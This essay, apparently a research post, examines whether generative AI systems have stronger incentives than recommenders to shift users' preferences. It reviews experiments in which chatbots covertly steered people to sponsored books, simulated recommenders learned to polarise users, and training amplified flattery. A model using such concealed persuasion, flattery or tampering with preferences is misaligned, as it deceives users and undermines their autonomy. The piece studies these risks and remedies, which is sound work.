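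τ₁ and τ₂ are the minimum standards, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalties, which training adjusts according to how far the videos fall short. Once a video meets both standards, improving its quality or match further is not directly rewarded, while getting more clicks and purchases always is. The standards therefore prevent certain kinds of bad video without limiting how strongly the system is optimized for feedback.

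Kuaishou's live test compared four versions of the system:

| Version | Ad revenue compared with the older ranking system |
|---|---|
| Model that predicts codes and retrieves existing videos | +3.53% |
| The same with better codes | +4.46% |
| Full system with generated videos | +5.46% |

The older ranking system is the baseline. The gains of 1.87% and about 0.96% mentioned earlier are the full system's gains over the first and second rows. The two improvements in selection added more than four times as much as the final step to generated videos. But they came first and may have captured the easiest gains, so this doesn't mean that better selection would always add more than generation.

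It's hard to judge how reliable the 0.96% is, because Cheng and colleagues don't report how long the test ran, how many users it included or the margin of error. Some of the 0.96% may also come from selection, since the reward training changed the model that predicts interests as well as the models that make videos.

The test also doesn't isolate the effect of making a video for one person. The system can show a stored video to anyone whose predicted codes match, so Kuaishou's generator is in effect a very fast way to fill gaps in a shared catalogue. Advertisers who knew which codes were missing might have produced some of the same gain. To find out, Kuaishou would have needed to test another version in which people filled the same gaps.

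Cheng and colleagues also ran tests off the live platform. Twenty evaluators made 1,000 comparisons between videos from the agents and videos from a fixed production process that did the same jobs in a set order. They preferred the agents' video in 52.9% of comparisons and the fixed process's video in 34.4%. The evaluators included engineers, product managers and advertising clients, so they weren't typical viewers. Training with the interest-matching reward raised the match score, measured using three AI models, from 0.71 to 0.83.

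These tests support the claim that the agents make better videos that follow instructions more closely. They provide little evidence about steering, because Cheng and colleagues kept the user-feedback reward in every test. Removing it would have shown how much the videos change when the system is rewarded for clicks and purchases, and whether those changes account for the extra revenue.

### Talking people into a book

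The experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* kept a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles fixed and changed what a chatbot said about it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive. A random fifth of the books each person saw counted as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

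One group used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten. The others used a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It retrieved five books at a time and listed the sponsored one first. In one version it described all the books neutrally, and in the others the researchers told it to steer people towards the sponsored one.

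| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The neutral and persuasive chatbots make the cleanest comparison because they used the same catalogue, search method and book order. Only the text differed, and the persuasive version added 34 percentage points. The conversational format had little effect without an instruction to persuade, since switching from the search page to the neutral chatbot added only 4 points, which could be chance.

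In the experiment, the persuasive chatbot beat putting a sponsored book first in the list, but that is a weak form of selection because four other books stay on the screen. A recommender could instead show more sponsored books. If three of the five were sponsored, people choosing at random would pick one 60% of the time, almost the same rate as with the persuasive chatbot. If all five were sponsored, the rate would be 100%.

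The chatbot's methods also overlapped with selection. Salvi and colleagues used three AI models to label the tactics in each book description. The persuasive chatbot nearly always praised the sponsored book and often linked it to what the person had said they liked. On average, it wrote 67 more words about the sponsored book than about the others. It also attached warnings to the other books or described them in a flat sentence. It rarely made outright false claims.

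The tactics most strongly associated with success made the other books less attractive. Using a tactic every time, rather than never, was associated with a 21-point increase in success for warnings, 19 for flat descriptions and 12 for personal appeals. These figures are correlations, because the chatbot chose its tactics to suit the conversation. Praise was so common that the researchers couldn't estimate its effect.

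A shop could use warnings and flat descriptions without generating anything during the conversation. It could store a flattering and a dull description of every book, about 11,000 in all, and show whichever suited the sponsor. Personal appeals and answers to unexpected questions are harder to write in advance. The experiment had no version with stored descriptions, so it can't show how much of the 34 points depended on writing new text for each person.

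### Labels, concealment and second thoughts

The label and warning reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 6 percentage points, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant. Sometimes the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. The result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that people resist a political chatbot more when they know it is trying to persuade them, but choosing a novel is much less contentious than choosing a policy.

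The chatbot was about 20 points less effective when it hid its intent. It made fewer personal appeals and described the other books more fully, so it had less opportunity to persuade. It was still much more effective than the neutral chatbot.

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22% of people noticed any bias from the ordinary persuasive chatbot, and they identified the books it was promoting with 80% accuracy. With the covert chatbot, 15% noticed bias, and their accuracy was 68%.

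Most people missed the generated persuasion, and they were even worse at detecting placement, whether on the search page or in the neutral chat. Generated persuasion therefore left more for users to notice than a change in the order of the books did. Being harder to detect doesn't make ranking the more dangerous method here, since it barely changed what people chose.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created real conviction, because people it had persuaded valued their books as much as anyone else did. Another reading is that few people cared much which book they got, which should make their choices easy to change. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of participants took the dollar.

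The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasive version, meaning roughly one in seven of those who had kept it now gave it up. The share fell by 3 points with the neutral chatbot and hardly at all with the search page. The warning and labels made no difference to the drop. Some people seem to have resented how they had come to choose the book.

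### From reactions and choices to preferences

The clearest side-by-side results measure different things:

| Study | Existing material | Generated material | Result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponce and colleagues | Up to 2,550 pictures | Images evolved for a neuron | Generated images better in 24 of 46 experiments, existing ones in 1 | Reaction |
| Gu and colleagues | Best 40 of 72,000 photographs | 40 images from BigGAN | No clear difference in two target areas, photographs better in the third | Reaction |
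| Chen and colleagues | Best 65 of 72,000 photographs | 65 altered photographs | No clear difference | Reaction |
| Cheng and colleagues | Stored video ads | Stored ads plus generated ones | About 0.96% more revenue | Reactions and purchases |
| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | Books with neutral descriptions | The same books with persuasive talk | 61.2% against 26.8% | Choice |

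None of these studies measured a lasting preference shift. The book experiment comes closest, but its participants made all their choices in a single session of about 11 minutes. Sponsorship was also random, so the chatbot didn't push anyone's taste in a consistent direction that researchers could have tested for in a follow-up a month later.

An experiment could test whether generated conversation shifts preferences more than recommendations do. Suppose a chatbot promotes science fiction to people who mostly read crime novels, and a recommender promotes it to a similar group by showing more of it. Both systems use the same catalogue, and a third group gets neutral recommendations. A month later, everyone chooses from a new list that neither system has arranged. If the chatbot group chooses more science fiction than the recommender group, the generated conversation has caused a larger preference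 shift.

A music service could run a similar test by steering folk listeners towards study beats, using existing songs for some and generated songs for others. It would have to clear the playlists and followed artists that people added during the steering, or at least measure their effect separately. Otherwise, these could keep bringing up study beats after the steering stopped, just as the accounts people followed during the experiment on X kept affecting their feeds afterwards.

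Such a test would need far more people than a brain-scanning study can include. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 1,600 people in each. For 0.03 standard deviations, about the size of the effect in the six-month experiment on social media feeds, they need about 17,400. Kuaishou has more than enough users for a test of that size and already compares versions of its system on them.

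## Whether generation strengthens the incentive to change users

A system's incentive to change users depends on how much it can change them and on what it earns before and after the change. For example, a generator might be able to change a listener's taste a great deal but still earn more by leaving it alone.

### The path through preferences

Kasirzadeh and Evans analyse this incentive with a causal influence diagram, a chart of the system's actions, the state of the world and the rewards, with arrows showing which affect which. For the music service, one path runs from playing a song to the listener's response and then to the reward, and engineers intend the service to use this path. Another runs from playing a song to the listener's preferences, then to their later responses and the later rewards.

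Preferences need their own place in the diagram because a system's records don't fully capture them. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

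A system has an instrumental control incentive on anything that lies on a path from its actions to its rewards. This only means that the system's actions could affect its reward by that route. To have an instrumental goal, the system must also be able to make a specific change that would raise its expected reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans use these ideas to define two conditions:

- User tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences at some point.
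- A system *exploits* user tampering if its effect on preferences changes what it learns to recommend in at least one situation.

Tampering can be learnable without any system exploiting it, because training may never find the strategy. The definition of exploiting is also very broad. It includes a music service that spaces out a favourite song so that the listener doesn't tire of it, and one that teaches someone to like jazz at their request.

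The diagram's arrows are the same whether the service chooses a song or composes it, so generation doesn't create the incentive. But the arrows don't indicate how large each effect is, so the diagram can't show whether generation makes the incentive stronger.

### A simulated news recommender

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation of political news tested whether a learning algorithm would exploit tampering. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and received a reward of 1 for each click. The five types of user started with different chances of clicking on each kind of article. A "strong left" user had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. A "moderate left" user had a 30% chance for left-wing articles, 25% for centrist ones and 10% for right-wing ones.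 Two right-wing types mirrored these, and the centrist type preferred centrist articles.

The researchers built a polarising effect into the simulation. Each time a left-wing user saw a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles rose by a random factor, up to a maximum of 75%. Right-wing users reacted the same way to left-wing articles. Studies have found that exposure to opposing views can polarise people, but the simulation greatly simplifies this. It therefore tests whether an algorithm will find and use such an effect, and provides no evidence about how strong the effect is in real users.

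The algorithm was Q-learning, which uses trial and error to estimate the long-run value of each action in each situation. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose its simple form because it provably converges on the best policy. With left-wing users, it learned to do the following:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly recommended left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leaning.
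2. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it mostly recommended left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists had no polarising effect built in, and the recommender gave them what they already preferred. The same three phases appeared with four types of user who were not in the training population. The reward contained nothing about opinions, whereas *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) used rewards that trained recommenders to polarise or depolarise simulated users on purpose.

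A much cruder policy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first ten steps and then sticking with whichever source had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that safer policies can earn about as much, yet repeated training still converged on tampering.

However, the crude policy also benefits from polarisation. About three of its ten random articles come from the source that polarises a left-wing or right-wing user, so it gets more clicks than it could if users' opinions never changed. A strong left user with fixed opinions would click on 12 of 30 articles on average, even if every article was left-wing. If the user reached the maximum click rate of 75% halfway through, the last 15 articles alone would produce about 11 clicks. The incentive to tamper may therefore be larger than the comparison suggests.

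### How to measure the incentive

The strength of the incentive can be defined as the most reward a system could get by changing a user's taste, minus the most it could get without changing it. The system benefits from changing the user's taste if the difference is positive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison. A system gives up some reward while it is influencing someone, so it benefits only if it later gains more than it gave up.

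Suppose a service has T steps in total and earns p per step by serving the listener's present taste. Changing that taste takes k steps, during which the service earns only s per step. It then earns q per step from the new taste. The strength of the incentive is:

(T − k)(q − p) − k(p − s)

The first part is the gain after the change, and the second is the opportunity cost.

More content can raise q, because the service can serve the new taste better, and reduce k, because better stepping stones make the change faster. Both effects strengthen the incentive. But more content also raises p, which weakens the incentive because the service earns more from leaving the listener alone. If p and q rise by the same amount, the incentive becomes slightly weaker, since the service collects p at every step but q only after the change is complete.

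### Ten weeks of folk or study beats

The following example uses invented numbers. Each step is a week, and the reward is the share of that week's songs that a folk music listener plays to the end.

A service with a fixed catalogue has little folk music that suits this listener, so it earns 0.3 a week, or 3.0 over ten weeks. If it spends the first three weeks shifting the listener's taste from folk to study beats, it earns 0.1 a week during the change and 0.7 a week for the remaining seven, for a total of 5.2. The service therefore earns more by tampering with the listener's taste.

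A generator can make folk that suits the listener much better, and earns 0.65 a week from it. It can also change the listener's taste in a single week. If the new taste still yields 0.7, tampering earns 0.1 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.4, compared with 6.5 for ten weeks of folk. The more powerful system now does slightly better by leaving the listener alone. If the generator is also better at making study beats, and the new taste yields 0.9, tampering again earns more than leaving the listener alone.

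| System | Serving the present taste | Changing the taste | Strength of the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 3.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Generator, new taste yields 0.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 | −0.1 |
| Generator, new taste yields 0.9 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 1.7 |

The catalogue's incentive is 2.2. For the generator, the faster change adds 1.2 to that, better folk music subtracts 3.5, and better study beats add 1.8. Even in the last row, the generator's incentive to tamper is weaker than the catalogue's. It would be stronger only if the new taste yielded more than about 0.96.

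The result depends heavily on how well the catalogue serves the listener before any tampering. Suppose the listener has a more common taste, and the catalogue service already earns 0.6 a week from it. Tampering would then leave the catalogue service 0.8 worse off over the ten weeks. The generator's figures stay the same, so its incentive to tamper is stronger than the catalogue service's in both cases, and is positive if the new taste yields 0.9. Generation could therefore reduce the incentive to change people with unusual tastes while increasing it for people whose tastes a catalogue already serves well.

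### Why one taste might pay more than another

A system benefits from tampering with a user's tastes only if the new taste leads to more engagement than the old one. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests two reasons why it might. More content may be available for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

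A good generator could largely remove the first reason by making as much folk music as study beats, but it can't remove the second this way. Someone who mildly likes folk may skip half of it however well it suits them, while a devoted fan plays everything. The generator would still get more plays by turning the casual listener into a fan.

Carroll and colleagues built a related incentive into a simulation. Users with particular preferences chose less randomly, so a recommender could engage them more reliably. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement achieved engagement of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice, and it changed users' preferences much more. The items users chose were worth −0.08 in total by their original preferences under the long-run recommender, compared with 1.99 under the short-run one.

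The difference of 1.78 is only a rough estimate of how much tampering raised engagement, because the short-sighted recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-run recommender would act on the incentive, and they note that real settings may differ.

The reward may include costs as well as engagement. A music service that pays royalties on musicians' songs but not on its own generated ones would make more profit if listeners came to prefer the generated ones. A service with only a catalogue lacks this incentive, although it may prefer songs with lower royalties. If the reward is profit, adding a generator could therefore give the service a new reason to shift listeners' tastes, towards generated songs.

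### What happens when content becomes more varied

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulated how the variety of content affects opinions. Each of the 500 users had an opinion on a topic, scored from −1 to 1. The available content took k stances, spaced evenly across the same range, so with k = 2 all of it was extreme. Over 1,000 rounds, the recommender favoured what a user had liked and watched before and what was popular with everyone.

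After each round, the user's new opinion was:

0.9 × [w × content + (1 − w) × current opinion] + 0.1 × starting opinion

Here w is the share of the content that the user watched. The last term keeps users partly anchored to their original view.

With only two stances, engagement was highest and opinions moved strongly towards the extremes. With three to nine, one piece of content, often neutral, tended to go viral and pull opinions towards it. With 11 or more, most users received content close to their original view, and opinions hardly changed.

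The anchor is too weak to explain that stability alone. Under the formula, a user who started out neutral and saw only content with a stance of 1 would end up at about 0.9. Opinions stayed stable mainly because the recommender had content that suited the opinions people already held. Better folk reduced the incentive in the same way in the ten-week example, and a generator could reduce it further by filling any remaining gaps in the content.

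But variety did not always protect users. With 21 stances, a recommender that relied more heavily on its past successes made an initially moderate population more polarised, increasing the spread of opinions by about a third. With 11 stances, polarisation also rose when popularity had less than half the weight in the recommender's choices. In this model, people watch more of the content on their own side when it is more extreme, and when they are more extreme themselves. So greater variety made moderate users easier to serve, but extreme users still watched more.

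The recommender also didn't plan ahead, so the simulation shows how a system that repeats its successes affects opinions, but not how much one that plans ahead could gain by changing them.

### How far ahead the system plans

Under the incentive formula, a service gains from tampering only if T is greater than k(q − s)/(q − p). With the numbers from the ten-week example, the catalogue service needs at least five weeks to gain from tampering. The generator needs at least 13 weeks if the new taste yields 0.7, but only four if it yields 0.9.

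Carroll and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind for a simplified setting, in which a person can be in one of two states of mind and can't go back after changing. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, influencing the person becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead. With a long enough horizon, even the generator's small advantage of 0.05 a week would make tampering worthwhile, almost regardless of how quickly it could change the listener's taste.

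Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. The system gets a reward of −100 the first time it shows Bob conspiracy content, because he dislikes it, and 100 each time after that. A system that plans over three or more steps will therefore always show him this content.

A short horizon also prevents a system from learning any strategy that takes longer than the horizon to carry out. This protection is weaker for a generator that can change tastes quickly. If a catalogue service needs three weeks to change a listener's tastes and a generator needs one, a two-week training period is too short for the catalogue service's strategy but long enough for the generator's.

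Shortening the horizon can also strengthen the incentive for some kinds of influence. Clickbait gets more clicks today but erodes people's trust in the recommendations. A system optimized only for the next click will keep showing it, while one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

### Repeated selection and retraining

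A system trained only on immediate rewards can still end up acting as if it planned ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, such as its audience. The paper calls an incentive to cause this shift *present* if doing so would improve the algorithm's performance, *revealed* if the algorithm would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the algorithm acts on it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

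They tested this with a simple game in which a learner chooses to cooperate or defect in each round. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in that round but raises it by 1 in the next. A learner that maximizes only its current reward should always defect, and under ordinary training it did.

The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. With large populations, many learners began to cooperate. Those that had cooperated in earlier rounds were receiving the benefits when the learners were compared, so selection favoured them. Each learner's training objective still covered only the current round.

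Krueger and colleagues found something similar in a simulation of news recommendation, in which they assumed that users become more interested in topics they see. Selecting among 20 recommenders every ten steps made their predictions more accurate, but also made users' interests change faster and further. Compared with equally accurate recommenders without selection, those with selection changed users more if they were over 60% accurate, and less if they were weaker.

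A music company could create the same pressure through ordinary product tests. Suppose it trains several versions of a model on immediate plays, gives each to a different group of listeners for a month and keeps the version with the most listening. A version whose early songs happened to change listeners' tastes in a way that increased their later listening would be more likely to be kept. This applies whether the versions select songs or compose them.

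One possible remedy is context swapping, which moves the learners between groups of users so that none of them benefits from the changes it has caused. It largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) repeated that simulation and found that swapping slowed the change in users' interests at first, but later made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more change.

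Retraining a generator on its own output can narrow both what it makes and what people like, even without any incentive to tamper. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model the process as follows:

1. The generator produces several candidates, and a user picks one, usually one that fits their current preferences.
2. Engineers retrain the generator on the picks.
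3. Users' preferences move towards the generator's average output.

If the engineers use only these picks, a small advantage can grow until the generator makes only one kind of item and users prefer that kind. Which kind wins depends on the starting point. For example, suppose the generator starts by making equal amounts of folk and beats, and each round of retraining raises the odds of folk by 10%. After 50 rounds, more than 99% of its output would be folk.

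Wei and colleagues prove that mixing in enough outside data at each round prevents this, and that the system then settles into the same state wherever it starts. A recommender's catalogue provides some of the same protection, because songs that nobody has chosen lately remain available, whereas a generator may lose the ability to make them. Retraining therefore gives generation another way to shift preferences, one that doesn't depend on how strong the incentive is.

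### Removing preferences from the reward

Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the incentive by changing how training scores each action. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to specify how it should be and deliberate influence could easily harm it. Their path-specific objective counts an action's effect on the reward only along paths that don't go through the delicate part. Each action gets the reward it would have earned if the user's preferences had followed some default course.

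In the ten-week example, the simplest default is that the listener's taste doesn't change. Study beats then score 0.1 every week, for a total of 1.0. Folk scores 3.0 for the catalogue service and 6.5 for the generator. With this default, changing the listener's taste never raises the score, however much the new taste would actually yield.

The system can still respond to changes that have other causes. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and an ordinary agent pushes them into the river. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path instead, but it takes the short path if the person is already in the river. Similarly, a music service with this objective would play study beats for a listener who had learned to like them from a friend.

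The default course can come from simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule about how preferences usually develop, or holding preferences fixed. In the news simulation, all three reduced the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

Some change remained because the simulated users always became more interested in what they saw, even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that tastes may not be stable when engineers repeatedly retrain a generator on what its users choose.

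The method is also demanding to apply. Engineers need a causal diagram of the system, a way to measure preferences, and a moral judgement about which parts of the system are delicate. They also have to estimate how a user would have reacted if their preferences had developed differently. Experiments can't determine this beyond a single step without further assumptions.

This estimate is likely to be harder for a generator, because the response model has to predict how a listener with a different taste would have reacted to a song that nobody has heard. It is also less clear which policy to use as the trusted one. Carroll and colleagues (2022) use random recommendations as a stand-in for how preferences would develop naturally. A random choice from a catalogue is easy to define, but what counts as random output from a generator depends on the model and its prompts.

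Using a person's earlier preferences as the standard can also serve them badly. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if a user became interested in politics of their own accord, a system relying on an outdated model of their preferences would keep showing them too little of it. Updating the model from the user's behaviour would solve that problem, but that behaviour may itself result from tampering.

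In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can even create a reason to change those preferences. In one example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

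One proposal allows a system to influence someone only if they would prefer the result to having no system at all, whatever preferences they came to have. This might let a service help someone who wants to learn to like jazz, if they would also be glad of it afterwards. But when a person's possible preferences conflict sharply, the only policy that meets this condition may be to do nothing.

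## Whether manipulation is easier for a generator to learn

A system may gain from changing a listener's taste but never learn how, because training can only reinforce a strategy the system has tried. A generator has more possible outputs to search than a recommender, which should slow learning. But most generators start from a model that has already learned much from human work, and engineers can train them on predicted reactions instead of testing every output on an audience.

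### Trial and error with more outputs

The Q-learning recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation chose among three kinds of news article 30 times, which allows about 2 × 10¹⁴ sequences. A chatbot that writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible replies, although nearly all of them are gibberish. The recommender could try each kind of article many times in similar situations, whereas a chatbot may never write the same reply twice. The chatbot can therefore learn only if feedback on one reply also changes how likely it is to write similar ones. A recommender with 100 million songs also has to generalise from one song to similar ones, so the gap between real recommenders and chatbots is smaller than the gap between these two examples.

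Feedback is also scarce. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, but they do this for only about 0.1% of replies, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025). To have an 80% chance of detecting that one version of the chatbot gets 10% more hearts than another, Meta would need about 1.7 million replies from each, so it can't test individual replies this way.

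Delay makes the problem worse for both kinds of system. Suppose a listener hears 50 songs a day during the ten-day detour into study beats described earlier. If the benefit shows up only afterwards, the training algorithm has to determine which of the 500 songs contributed to it.

### What a pretrained model already knows

Language models first learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, including sales pitches, speeches, love letters and arguments, so they don't have to discover persuasion by trial and error. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI that beat champion debaters was prompted to persuade people by providing information.

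An older and larger study measured how much of this ability comes from pretraining. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, moved opinions by about 6 points on a 100-point scale before any training for persuasion. Among models given the same training after pretraining, ten times as much pretraining computation added about 1.8 points.

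Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, also seems to develop early in training. *Don't Blame the Preferences* (2026) tracks it through every saved stage of several openly documented models and attributes it mainly to pretraining and to fine-tuning on example answers, not to the later training on people's preferences.

Training on audience reactions can therefore start by amplifying habits the model already has. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are flattering and users always prefer them. Engineers draw four replies to each message, keep the one users like best, and retrain the chatbot to write like the winners. A flattering reply wins unless all four lack flattery, so each round raises the share of flattering replies from p to 1 − (1 − p)⁴. In four rounds, the share goes from 1% to 4%, 15%, 47% and 92%. If only one reply in a million were flattering, it would take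 about ten rounds to pass 50%. With fewer than a million or so samples, the first round would probably contain no flattery to reward.

In this example, the speed of learning depends on how often the chatbot flatters people at the start, not on how many other things it could have written. So the size of the search is mostly not an obstacle to learning strategies that are common in human writing.

A music generator's training teaches it less than a language model's does about how preferences change, because recordings don't show how listeners' tastes changed after hearing them. A language model that plans playlists or writes prompts for the music generator could supply some of that knowledge, since people have written a lot about acquired tastes, but it could do the same for a recommender.

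### Three ways to use a response model

The simplest way to use predicted reactions is best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and shows the audience only the one with the highest predicted score. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a response model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each turn would change a person's opinion. They then drew at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. By the formula given earlier, choosing the best of 12 applies only about 1.6 nats of optimization.

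Training models to imitate persuasive conversations worked less well. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations and found no significant gain. Selecting among candidate replies also did little for commercial models, adding about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their replies were too alike for the choice to matter much.

That response model comes closer to rewarding a preference shift than one trained on clicks, because its target was a change of opinion. However, the change was immediate, and the researchers set out to persuade people. In a separate follow-up, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

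Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator produces an output, the response model scores it, and training makes outputs with above-average scores more likely. Engineers usually subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting model, to keep the generator from drifting too far. With this penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

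This follows because, at the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. The quantity score − β × ln(new probability/old probability) must therefore be the same for every output.

Under this formula, an output that the starting model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, but a rare output can become common. If β is 0.1 and a manipulative reply scores 0.5 higher than the alternatives, its odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A reply that the starting model wrote once in 1,000 times would then appear about 13% of the time.

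The last method is gradient training, the step-by-step adjustment that Karpathy's argument relies on. It works if the response model is also a neural network and the output consists of continuous numbers, such as pixel values or sound samples. For a song with 100 adjustable features, a single calculation shows which way to move all 100 to raise the predicted reaction. Testing one feature at a time would take about 100 tests, even without noise. The method doesn't apply directly to text, because there is nothing halfway between two words. A recommender can calculate the same changes, but it can only look for an existing song that has them.

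### Advertisements trained on clicks

Meta has trained a generator on reactions from real audiences. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model for the tool in Meta's advertising system that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Advertisers had often tested several human-written texts with the same image, title and target audience. From these tests, the researchers collected about 7 million pairs of texts and noted which text in each pair had the higher click rate.

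They trained a response model to give each text a score r, so that the probability of text 1 beating text 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). On new pairs it picked the winner about 57% of the time, only a little better than a coin flip. They then used reinforcement learning to maximise the average of:

score − β × KL divergence − α × length

The length penalty was necessary because training otherwise made the ads too long.

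A response model that is right 57% of the time can still be useful. If its scores and the actual click rates both follow bell curves, 57% accuracy implies a correlation of about 0.22. Picking the best of 12 texts by predicted score would raise the actual click rate by about 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 1.63 for perfect predictions. Noise in the click data caused some of the errors. With 2,000 views, the minimum in the data, a text whose true click rate is 3% will typically have a measured rate about 0.4 percentage points too high or too low.

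Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers. Half had access to AdLlama, and half to a model trained to imitate well-written ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. That estimate is uncertain, and the increase could plausibly be anywhere from just under 1% to about 13%.

The advertisers decided which suggestions to use, and those with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their ads. Facebook favours the versions that perform best, so part of the gain may have come from giving it more versions to choose from.

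AdLlama shows that a generator can learn from people's reactions, but it doesn't show user tampering. The reward was based only on clicks on the ad itself, and the training data didn't record what the same people clicked on later, so training couldn't have rewarded an ad for changing someone's taste. Jiang and colleagues also trained the model only once, on ads that people had written. They suggest feeding the results of the model's own ads back into training. That could select for ads that change people, but only if one ad affects how people respond to the next.

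TikTok has since extended the approach to whole videos, in a system that Bu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgenticGen*. A language model that can also process images and video chooses a strategy, such as re-editing an advertiser's footage or generating new scenes, and writes detailed instructions for separate video generators and editing tools to carry out. Training changes only the language model, so the method is closer to Karpathy's suggestion of revising the prompts than to adjusting a video network using gradients.

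To get fair comparisons, TikTok showed users 12 generated videos for each product at random, then paired the one with the highest click rate with the one with the lowest. A response model trained on a million such pairs correctly identified the video with the higher click rate 60.85% of the time. The planning model was first trained on pairs of its own past plans to favour those behind the more-clicked videos. It then generated groups of new plans for the same product, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Together, these two stages raised the click rate by 2.72% and the rate of purchases and other conversions by 2.63%. These gains are modest, like the gain from Kuaishou's generated videos.

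Bu and colleagues trained a second response model, on human judgments, to penalise clickbait and visual defects. Its predictions matched human reviewers' choices on 69.5% of pairs but the click data on only 53.3%, so reviewers' judgments of ad quality barely predict which ad gets clicks. Adding its score to the reward raised the win rate for quality against the system's earlier videos from 51.7% to 55.9%, while the win rate for predicted clicks fell only from 61.0% to 60.5%. Both win rates are based on the response models' own scores, though, so real viewers might disagree.

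Neither company's response model had access to an individual viewer's history, so the generators could learn what works on an audience in general, but not how to lead one person from one taste to another.

### A chatbot trained to get hearts

A chatbot does have access to what its user has said so far. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million of the Meta chatbot's replies to predict which ones would get a heart from the user. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, all with rewards for helpfulness and safety. One version also had a small reward for predicted hearts, and another had a larger one. During training, each version generated four replies at a time and learned from the best.

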